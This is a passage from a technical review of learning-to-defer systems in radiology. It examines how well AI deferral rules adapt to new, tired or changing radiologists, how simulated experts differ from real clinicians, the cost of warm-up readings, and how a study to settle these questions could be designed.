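The simulated experts' accuracy rises as they warm up, then declines slowly, then quickly, and finally levels off. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, they start at 70% to 90% accuracy, peak at 80% to 100% and can fall to between 40% and 50%. Each training session uses a new curve drawn from these ranges. Averaged over all coverage levels, the system scored 74.0%, compared with 71.0% for L2D-Pop and 66.3% for the expert-agnostic method. On Chaoyang, a set of colon tissue images, the scores were 84.1%, 82.7% and 82.4%.

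Zhang and colleagues also tested the system on patterns it had not specifically trained on. When experts fell from above 90% accuracy to below 50% within 80 steps, the system scored 71.7%, against 67.5% for the best competing system. A version trained on exactly this pattern scored 72.4%, only 0.7 points higher.

This result is more encouraging for unseen experts than those of the drift experiments, but the system doesn't adapt to individuals. It gets no feedback on whether the expert's answers are right, so it treats someone who tires quickly the same as someone who hardly tires if both have received the same cases. In effect, it applies a rule for the average expert and adds a workload counter. The rival methods had no such counter, which must explain part of the system's lead.

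The counter also starts at zero each session, on the assumption that people recover only overnight. A hospital's counter would leave out any scans a radiologist had already read that day for a teleradiology company or another hospital. It also wouldn't account for recovery during a lunch break. Difficult scans add the same amount to the counter as easy ones, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

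They checked the model against one clinical record, in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms read in a row. Their system still did best when a simulated expert followed this decline. Only the shape of the decline came from real readers, though. The images were again of colon tissue, and the simulated expert's errors were random.

### Learning while the staff changes

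Both approaches need a training period before the system goes into use. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, by Montreuil and colleagues, describes a system that starts with no data and learns from its own decisions. For each case, it receives the input and a list of available experts, then either predicts a label or picks an expert. It finds out only whether the chosen answer was right, not what the other experts would have said. If its own label is wrong and there are more than two possible labels, it doesn't find out which one was correct.

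Every label and every expert has a score, a weighted sum of the input's features. When the system compares scores, it leaves out experts who are off duty but keeps their weights for their return. A new expert's weights start at zero, so nothing the system has learned about other experts carries over.

If the system always chose the option with the highest score, it would not learn about the alternatives. It therefore makes some decisions at random, with equal chances for every label and every available expert. When a random choice turns out to be informative, the system gives it extra weight in proportion to how unlikely that choice was, which corrects for the options it rarely tries.

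The paper's guarantee concerns regret, the system's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed strategy that someone could have chosen with hindsight. In the version published in the conference proceedings, Montreuil and colleagues prove that after T cases regret grows no faster than

(n + n_e) · T^(2/3),

where n is the number of labels and n_e the number of different experts who have appeared. Divided by T, the average regret per case shrinks towards zero, but halving the guaranteed average takes eight times as many cases. Under a low-noise condition, the power falls to 1/2 and four times as many are enough. The paper's full text has a less favorable bound, in which the number of labels and experts enters with a power of 3/2.

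This guarantee applies only over the long run, and it leaves out a constant that could be large. It doesn't cover a locum who stays for a week, and each additional locum raises the limit. The best fixed strategy is also a modest standard when people change. If a radiologist reads well in the morning and badly in the afternoon, a fixed strategy can account for this only if the input includes the time of day and a weighted sum can capture the relationship. The proof also assumes that the set of available strategies is rich enough for the surrogate loss to reach its ideal value on every case.

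In one experiment, a system sorted 100,000 news articles into four categories with the help of three simulated experts. Each expert was reliable on two categories, but those categories changed over time, as did the experts' availability. The system's choices stayed selective, and the experts were usually right on the articles they received. The experiment could tolerate many mistakes because it had so many articles and put no patients at risk.

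### The feedback trap

A system that learns from deferred cases can stop learning about an expert if it stops deferring to them. Suppose a radiologist is normally right 90% of the time on some kind of image and the AI 80%. After a bad night, the radiologist falls to 70%. The system lowers its estimate of the radiologist's accuracy below 80% and stops deferring these images. The next day the radiologist is back at 90%, but the system has no new results with which to correct its estimate.

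Only estimates that are too low tend to persist, because an estimate that is too high leads to deferrals whose results correct it. Over time, such a system would tend to underuse people who have improved or recovered. A newcomer who makes early mistakes is especially at risk, because the system has no earlier record to weigh against those mistakes.

In practice, the system rarely loses all evidence of whether a tired radiologist has recovered. It probably still defers some images on which the AI is weak, and the radiologist's results on those give some evidence of their general condition. But these are hard cases, so even a recovered radiologist will make more mistakes on them than on the images the system has stopped sending. A system that counts right and wrong answers without allowing for difficulty could take the extra errors as a sign of continued fatigue.

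Mou and colleagues propose deferring now and then just to gather feedback, as the online method does, but that method's basic schedule would put more patients at risk than any hospital could accept. It uses the lottery for half of the first eight cases, a tenth of decisions by the thousandth case and about one in twenty by the ten-thousandth. Over 10,000 chest X-rays with two possible diagnoses and one radiologist on duty, the method would use the lottery for about 690 decisions. A third of those, or 230, would give the patient the wrong diagnosis, including in some cases that the AI or the radiologist would almost certainly have got right.

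Limiting what the lottery may choose can make the method safer. A hospital only wants to learn about the radiologist, so it could defer extra cases at random and otherwise let the AI answer, without ever issuing a random diagnosis. If the AI is more accurate than the radiologist, each extra deferral raises the chance of error by the difference in their accuracy. In the example, deferring an image raises the chance of error by 10 percentage points if the radiologist has not recovered, and lowers it by the same amount if they have.

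A system that explores at a safe rate learns slowly. To tell a radiologist who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time, with odds of 20 to 1, it needs about 26 results on average. If it tests one image in 20, that takes around 520 images. It could detect a change that lasts for months, such as growing experience or mental decline, but not changes within a single shift.

The results also have to arrive in time. In Mou and colleagues' tests, the longest delay, ten images, cut the contribution of feedback for annotator 454 from 0.36 to 0.15 points. Flipping 30% of the results at random did less damage. A hospital may wait weeks for a biopsy, or years for a missed cancer to appear, and by then the fatigue that caused the mistake has passed.

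Old scans with established diagnoses avoid both problems. A hospital could slip a few into the day's work as a continuing warm-up and score the answers at once, without any risk to patients. But this takes up radiologists' time, which a short-staffed department lacks most. The scoring also produces an hour-by-hour record of each radiologist's mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using them only to decide when to defer.

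*Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids exploration altogether. Its experts are forecasting models instead of people, and each consultation can carry a fee. The system first trains on an archive in which every available expert forecast the same events. It learns how their forecasts vary together, using one hidden state shared by all the experts and a separate one for each.

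Consulting one expert also updates the system's estimates for the others, including those who are absent. If the expert's forecast is higher than expected, the system raises its estimates for experts whose forecasts usually move in the same direction. The variance of its estimate for another expert falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the two experts. A correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the variance, and a correlation of 0.9 removes 81%.

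On data from Delhi, Jena and Melbourne, the method had a lower cost than all eight rivals. On the Jena data, its cost was 2.50, against 2.77 for the best rival. Adding exploration to the same model made it worse. When experts left and came back, remembering them was only slightly better than starting afresh (2.906 against 2.915 on the Jena data).

The method escapes the trap because it receives the true outcome in every round, even when the system consulted no one. Radiology rarely provides such complete feedback, especially for scans that the AI has cleared as normal. The required archive is also hard to build, since many readers must have judged the same cases. Separating shared from private states could still be useful. A new scanner or an unfamiliar disease may affect the whole department, so the system could learn something about the other radiologists from one radiologist's results.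 A sleepless night affects only one person, and the system could not detect it from colleagues' results. Newcomers can join without retraining, but someone has to supply the numbers that describe how they relate to the group.

### Does receiving deferred cases change the reader?

Installing an L2D system may itself change how a training expert makes decisions. The demonstrations usually come from ordinary work, in which the radiologist reads a normal mixture of scans. Once the system is running, the same person sees only the cases it defers. The standard loss treats the expert's decision m on each case as fixed, regardless of which other cases the rejector defers. If the mixture affects how people read scans, q(x) depends on the deferral rule, and the rule that was best for the recorded decisions may no longer be best.

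Disease is more common among deferred cases than among all cases. Suppose that 60 women in 10,000 have breast cancer and the AI clears 6,500 mammograms, missing two cancers. The radiologist then reads 3,500 mammograms with 58 cancers, so the share with cancer rises from 0.6% to 1.7%. Knowing that the AI deferred a case is useful to radiologists because they can't extract everything from an image. It wouldn't help a reader who could, because the AI chose the cases by looking at the same images. A radiologist who uses this information will report suspicious findings more readily, and so will find more cancers but also raise more false alarms.

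Cancer detection and recalls both rose in the Spanish screening trial, where radiologists read only the mammograms that the AI had not excluded. A lower threshold for recall could explain both increases, but so could other parts of the new procedure, and the trial did not separate their effects.

The order of cases may matter too. Mou and colleagues mention the gambler's fallacy, the feeling that a negative case is due after several positive ones. A pile with more disease would produce more such runs and contain fewer of the simple scans that give the radiologist some rest. But the radiologist also reads fewer cases in total, so fatigue could rise or fall, and a counter that treats all cases alike would not detect the change.

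In the simulations of expert drift and fatigue, experts change with time (Mou and colleagues) or with the number of cases (Zhang and colleagues), but they don't react to the kind of cases they receive or to knowing that an AI selected them. An experiment could measure these reactions by giving the same radiologists the same scans twice, once mixed into an ordinary day's cases and once among deferred cases, and telling only some of them how the cases were chosen.

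Until such measurements exist, a hospital can reduce the problem by collecting demonstrations under the conditions in which the system will run. For a stand-in, the warm-up set would need about as many difficult and abnormal scans as the deferred pile. It would also need some of the scans that the AI normally keeps, in case the stand-in reads those better than the AI does.

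## Do results from simulated experts carry over to real clinicians?

Almost all the evidence that a system can adapt to a new expert comes from simulated experts. A simulated expert can label 50,000 images at no cost, and researchers know exactly how accurate it is on each one. Whether the results apply to a hospital depends on how closely its radiologists resemble the simulated experts.

### How researchers build a simulated expert

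The usual simulated expert, like those in the L2D-Pop tests, is always right in its specialty. On any other image, it gives the true label with probability p and otherwise picks one of the K labels at random, so it is right with probability

p + (1 − p) / K.

Researchers also control how much deferral can help when they choose the simulated experts and the classifier. Ramgolam and colleagues set their experts' accuracy at about 80%, where deferral clearly helps, because a system rarely defers to very weak experts and nearly perfect ones make the classifier redundant. They also deliberately used a small, fallible network as the classifier, which they describe as common practice in L2D research. It was right on 76.3% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 90.47% for the classifier in one of Mozannar and Sontag's tests.

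Real people label CIFAR-10 images much more accurately than many simulated experts do. Mou and colleagues report that people were right 94.9% of the time on average. The simulated specialists with whom L2D-Pop had its clearest advantage were right about 27% of the time. Such large differences between experts exaggerate both the harm from a mismatch and the benefit of correcting it.

### What the simulation leaves out

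Some fractures are obvious, while others are hairline cracks that many readers miss. The usual simulated expert is equally good at both, because its accuracy depends only on the label. This makes adaptation look easier than it is, because the system only has to estimate one accuracy per class from the context set, and that estimate applies to every new image in the class.

*Identity-Free Deferral* also describes each expert by their accuracy on each class, and argues that experts in medical imaging differ mainly in which classes they read well. That is plausible for a neuroradiologist and a chest specialist, but less so for two chest specialists, one of whom misses faint nodules. Some simulations include differences within a class. In a CIFAR-100 test by Hemmer and colleagues, the system had to assign each image to one of 20 groups, but each expert was strong on some of the 100 smaller classes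 within those groups. When an expert guessed, the guess tended to resemble the true class, as a person's mistake might.

A more serious omission is that the usual simulated expert doesn't reflect how often people and AIs find the same images hard. Within each class, its mistakes are independent of the classifier's. Suppose an AI and a radiologist are each right on 90% of images. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on only 1%, so a perfect rejector could reach 99% accuracy. If the radiologist instead misreads half of the images the AI gets wrong, the limit falls to 95%.

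Shared difficulty can also make an accurate context set misleading. In an invented example, half of all fractures are obvious and half are hairline:

| Fracture | AI right | New radiologist right |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 98% | 97% |
| Hairline | 70% | 63% |

A warm-up on randomly chosen fractures would correctly estimate the radiologist's average accuracy at 80%. A system that uses this average would keep the obvious fractures and defer the hairline ones, because the average implies that the radiologist would beat the AI by 10 points on them. The radiologist is actually 7 points worse than the AI on hairline fractures. Simulations that don't make the AI's hard cases harder for the expert too therefore make adaptation look easier and more valuable than it is.

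The simulation also makes adaptation look easier because its experts guess evenly among the labels and so have no threshold for reporting a finding. With a real reader, the system has to learn both sensitivity and specificity for each finding. If 5% of patients have a finding, a random set of 140 X-rays would include about seven from patients who have it, which is little evidence about sensitivity.

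In another respect, simulation may make adaptation look harder than it is with real clinicians. If radiologists who over-report one finding tend to over-report others, a system could use a radiologist's record on common findings to predict how they handle rare ones. This would help little with a simulated specialist, whose accuracy in one class is mostly unrelated to their accuracy in the rest.

Finally, the true label in a simulation is correct by definition, but for many chest findings it is a panel's opinion. If the panel is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions, independently of the reader, a radiologist who is right 90% of the time would agree with it 86% of the time, and one who is right 70% of the time would agree 68% of the time. The measured gap would shrink from 20 points to 18, making the two radiologists harder to tell apart.

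Differences in convention can do more damage than random errors. If a stand-in learned a different rule for when a heart counts as enlarged, the difference would look like a lack of skill in the context set. An AI trained on the local panel's labels would follow the panel's convention, so the system would defer too few of these cases to the stand-in. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) addresses the wider problem of how the choice of reference defines measured performance. Simulations leave out differences in convention, which again makes adaptation look easier.

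### Tests with real people's decisions

Several papers use real people's answers but merge the people into composites. Mozannar and Sontag's CIFAR-10 expert drew each answer from those of fifty crowdworkers. Montreuil and colleagues combined annotators into three groups and added noise to the answers. In one test, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* draws several people's labels for each image, so "expert 1" can be a different worker from one image to the next. These tests include realistic mistakes, but they can't show whether a system adapts to an individual. Mou and colleagues kept three individuals separate when they replayed real answers, but they had also used those answers to build the training data.

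Hemmer and colleagues used one radiologist's real readings from a public collection of 4,374 chest X-rays. The collection includes individual radiologists' readings and a three-person panel's verdict on four findings. The researchers chose the radiologist who had read the most images, and they chose airspace opacity as the finding because it was present about as often as it was absent. This left 2,350 images, and they set aside the images from 20% of the patients for testing.

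With twelve of these readings, six for each answer, Mozannar and Sontag's method reached 99.1% of its full-data accuracy, and two other L2D methods reached 98.8%. But reporting accuracy this way can make a substantial loss look small. If training on the full data gave 90% accuracy and the AI alone gave 88%, a system at 99.1% of the full-data accuracy would score 89.2%, losing 0.8 of the 2 points that deferral added.

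Twelve readings also provide little information about a radiologist. One with 90% accuracy has a 34% chance of making two or more mistakes in 12 readings, while one with 80% accuracy has a 27% chance of making at most one. The good result must therefore depend partly on other information in the system, such as the true labels of all the training images.

Hemmer and colleagues also checked whether generating the missing readings made the system less fair. Differences in accuracy between age groups grew with all three methods, by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points on average. Differences between men and women shrank with two methods and grew slightly with the third. They found no evidence of a systematic increase in bias. The roughly 470 test images were split into five age groups, so changes of this size could be due to chance.

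The same radiologist supplied the training readings and the test decisions, so the system was not tested on a new expert. The test shows that developers may be able to fit a system to one known radiologist with few readings, but not that a system trained on some radiologists can adapt to another.

In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) used Collab-CXR, the public data set of the 324 X-rays from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Different radiologists had read different images, and a separate rejector for each reader would have had too little data, so they combined the readings, from up to ten radiologists per image, into one "meta-expert". They describe this as the first evaluation of L2D on real medical images with human readings, although the study by Hemmer and colleagues came three years earlier.

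Sun and colleagues tested ordinary L2D and a version with a third option, deferring the case and showing the radiologist the AI's prediction. They suggest this could help out of hours, when the doctor on duty may not have the ideal specialty. On the two larger data sets, the human readings were real, but the AI and the effect of its assistance were simulated. The table shows accuracy in percent.

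| Data | AI alone | Radiologists alone | Ordinary L2D | L2D with the third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.0 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 97.5 |
| CheXpert | 91.0 | 90.2 | 95.0 | 98.8 |
| VinDr-CXR | 93.3 | 94.0 | 95.3 | 96.9 |

Ordinary L2D did no better than the AI alone when both the AI and the radiologists were real, but it did better when the AI was simulated. This could be because the real AI and the radiologists tend to fail on the same images. The simulated AI's mistakes were random flips of the true answer, at a different rate for each finding, so for any given finding they were no more likely on images that radiologists find hard. Sun and colleagues instead suggest that the system overfitted the small Collab-CXR data set, and their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

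The 97.5% figure is not clear evidence for case-by-case deferral either. A rejector reached it with only the name of the finding as input, so for a given finding it made the same choice for every patient. Adding general image features lowered its accuracy to 94.4%. The gain therefore came from differences between findings, and the system did not have to recognize which individual images a radiologist reads better. Since the AI, the unaided radiologists and the assisted radiologists all averaged about 92%, each would have to be much better than the others on some findings to reach 97.5% this way. This result needs confirmation on more than 324 images.

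### When the new experts are real people

The closest test of adaptation to new people comes from *Identity-Free Deferral*, which used ImageNet-16H, a set of photographs in 16 categories with labels from human annotators. The photographs have different levels of added noise, which makes them harder to recognize. The table shows system accuracy in percent, averaged over deferral budgets, from Wizwand's benchmark lists *Learning to Defer on ImageNet-16H ID* and *Learning to Defer on ImageNet 16H OOD*. "Similar" annotators had strengths like those in the training group, and "unlike" annotators were out-of-distribution experts.

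| Noise level | Identity-free, similar | Identity-free, unlike | L2D-Pop, similar | L2D-Pop, unlike | L2D-Pop with attention, similar | L2D-Pop with attention, unlike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 76 | 76 | 75 | 74 | 72 | 73 |
| 110 | 72 | 71 | 69 | 68 | 68 | 67 |
| 125 | 64 | 66 | 62 | 63 | 59 | 61 |

The identity-free method beat the better version of L2D-Pop by 2 to 3 points when tested with annotators unlike those in the training group. *Identity-Free Deferral* reports a larger lead with simulated experts, of up to 6 points on blood cells. An ordinary multi-expert system, tested only with annotators similar to the training group, scored between 54% and 66%.

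L2D-Pop's accuracy changed by only about a point when the annotators were unlike those in training. In tests with the narrowest simulated specialists in the 2025 preprint *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, its accuracy fell by 8 to 18 points. Part of the difference may be chance, because at the highest noise level every method did better with the dissimilar annotators, who also got more of the images deferred to them right. But real people naming objects in photographs probably also differ less than simulated specialists do, since a person who is good at identifying dogs can still recognize a chair.

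These results suggest that deferring to an unfamiliar expert is less risky with real people than in the simulations, at least for everyday objects. Radiologists could differ more from one another, especially across parts of the body. The results also don't include scores for an average-expert system or for the classifier alone, so they don't show whether adapting to each person was worthwhile.

No study published by December 2026 appears to have tested an adaptive deferral rule on radiologists whose decisions were not used to train it. CoDoC and the German mammography system, whose deferral rules don't adapt to the individual reader, have both been tested with readers who were not part of their training. The medical evidence on how adaptive rules handle new experts comes from simulated experts, and in Tailor and colleagues' tests, many of these had the same specialty as an expert seen in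 training.

### What warm-up readings cost

A context set takes up clinicians' working time. In the AlphaGalileo press release *Optimising Human–AI collaboration to reduce clinical workload and improve cancer diagnostic accuracy*, Gustavo Carneiro, who worked on *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, says radiologists read an average of 50 cases a day. He was describing a radiologist who made a misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day. The average is only a rough guide, because some scans take much longer than others.

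At 50 readings a day, the warm-up sets would take the following time:

| Warm-up | Readings | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Hemmer and colleagues, one finding | 12 | 0.2 |
| L2D-Pop, CIFAR-10 or traffic signs | 50 | 1 |
| L2D-Pop, skin lesions | 140 | 2.8 |
| Finding a radiologist's best class among seven, with 95% confidence (earlier example) | 280 | 5.6 |
| *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, skin lesions, with a new deferral rate | 840 | 16.8 |

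A locum who stays for one week and spends 2.8 days on warm-up readings has time for only about 110 patients' scans. If adapting to this person prevents one mistake in every hundred scans, the hospital would avoid about one mistake, while 140 other scans would wait for someone else. If the locum stayed for 60 working days, the same warm-up would prevent about 29 mistakes. A long context set therefore makes more sense for a new member of staff than for someone covering for a few days.

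Each warm-up case also needs an answer that the hospital can trust. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), a project of the Radiological Society of North America, shows how much work this can take. The project recruited 17 chest specialists from ten institutions in four countries, with 2 to 26 years of experience. Three of the specialists independently checked the labels that a language model had already extracted for each X-ray.

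At that standard, 140 warm-up cases would need 420 specialist reviews, or 8.4 working days if each review took as long as an ordinary reading. A hospital could reuse the cases with every newcomer, so the panel would do most of its work only once, but each newcomer would still need 2.8 days to read them. The hospital would need fresh cases when the scanners change or when returning locums start to remember the old ones.

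Most radiologists would look alike on a warm-up set of clear cases, so a hospital would learn little from it about how a newcomer reads the doubtful scans that the system is most likely to defer. But the hospital might want to leave doubtful cases out because nobody can score them with confidence. In the RSNA project, for example, reviewers could answer "Agree Mostly" when labels were plausible but a finding was subtle or open to interpretation.

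### Using readings from the archive

A radiologist who has worked at a hospital for years has left thousands of readings in its archive. Using these readings takes no extra reading time, and they reflect normal work, including access to the patient's history. The readings are written reports, but language models can extract labels from them.

Scoring a radiologist's past reports again requires a trusted answer that is independent of them. If the only diagnosis on file comes from the radiologist's own report, the radiologist would get a perfect score. Later biopsies and scans provide independent answers, but mostly for patients whose first report raised a suspicion, so an archive reveals false alarms better than missed disease. Old readings may also be misleading if the radiologist had help from an AI or a colleague, or now reads scans differently.

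Hospitals most need archived readings from locums and teleradiologists, but are least likely to have them. Other hospitals and teleradiology companies usually hold the scans these radiologists have read, and privacy law may prevent them from sharing the scans. The companies may also not want to reveal how accurate their radiologists are, and a hospital that doesn't know who will read a scan can't request that person's record.

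The tally in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* is a partial solution. A locum could carry the counts for each diagnosis between hospitals without any patient data, whereas L2D-Pop needs the images. But hospitals would have to agree on how to define each diagnosis, and someone other than the locum should certify the record.

A long record from easier cases could also take many new cases to correct. Suppose a locum was right on 90% of 500 fractures elsewhere but is right on only 80% at the new hospital, where the fractures are subtler. If the system gave old and new readings equal weight, it would still estimate the locum's accuracy at 85% after 500 more fractures. The hospital should therefore give each outside reading much less weight than one of its own.

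### A study that would settle the question

A convincing study would train a system on radiologists from several hospitals and test it on radiologists from others, with no overlap in radiologists or patients. The test group should include locums and generalists as well as specialists. The AI should be one that a hospital would use, since a deliberately weak classifier makes deferral look better.

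Each new radiologist would first read a warm-up set and then a separate set of test cases, all without help from the AI. The AI would read the test cases too. With both answers on record, researchers could work out what any deferral rule would have decided, so the same readings would allow a comparison of four arrangements:

- the AI alone
- the radiologist alone
- the average-expert rule
- a rule that adapts to the radiologist

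The average-expert and adaptive rules should defer the same number of cases. Otherwise, one rule could do better because humans read more cases, not because it chose better which cases to defer. Researchers could also repeat the analysis with 0, 12, 50 and 140 warm-up readings to see how many are worth collecting.

A new hospital has different images and different radiologists, and either could make the system less accurate. To separate the two effects, some of the radiologists whose readings trained the system should read images from the new hospitals, and some of the new radiologists should read images from the old ones. The reference diagnoses should come from biopsies or follow-up where possible, and otherwise from a panel that includes none of the radiologists being tested. Scoring the results against a second panel would show how much they depend on local conventions.

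The study should report results for each radiologist, because an average can hide harm. If the adaptive rule raised accuracy by 2 points with eight radiologists and lowered it by 5 points with two others, the average would still rise by 0.6 points. The study should also report sensitivity and specificity separately, since a rule could raise accuracy while missing more disease.

Individual results need many readings. Let d be the share of cases on which exactly one of two rules leads to a right answer, and n the number of test cases. When the rules are close in accuracy, the standard error of the difference between them is about

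√(d / n).

If d is 6%, testing one radiologist on 100 cases gives a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, too large to detect a gain of 1 or 2 points. With 1,000 cases, the standard error falls to 0.8 points, but each radiologist would need 20 working days. If 40 radiologists each read 100 different cases, the standard error of the average benefit would be about 0.4 points, or more if the benefit varies widely between radiologists. A practical study could give every radiologist a moderate number of cases and a smaller group many more.

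Researchers could try a smaller version now with the Collab-CXR readings. They wouldn't need to pool the radiologists as Sun and colleagues did, because L2D-Pop and the expert-agnostic method each train one rejector for everyone. Most of the radiologists read only 30 patients' X-rays without AI, so splitting these evenly into warm-up and test cases would leave about 15 patients in each set, with 14 findings per patient. That is too few to judge individual radiologists, and the experiment couldn't test a change of hospital because the images come from a single source. But with many radiologists held out, it could show whether adapting to a new reader beats the average-expert rule.
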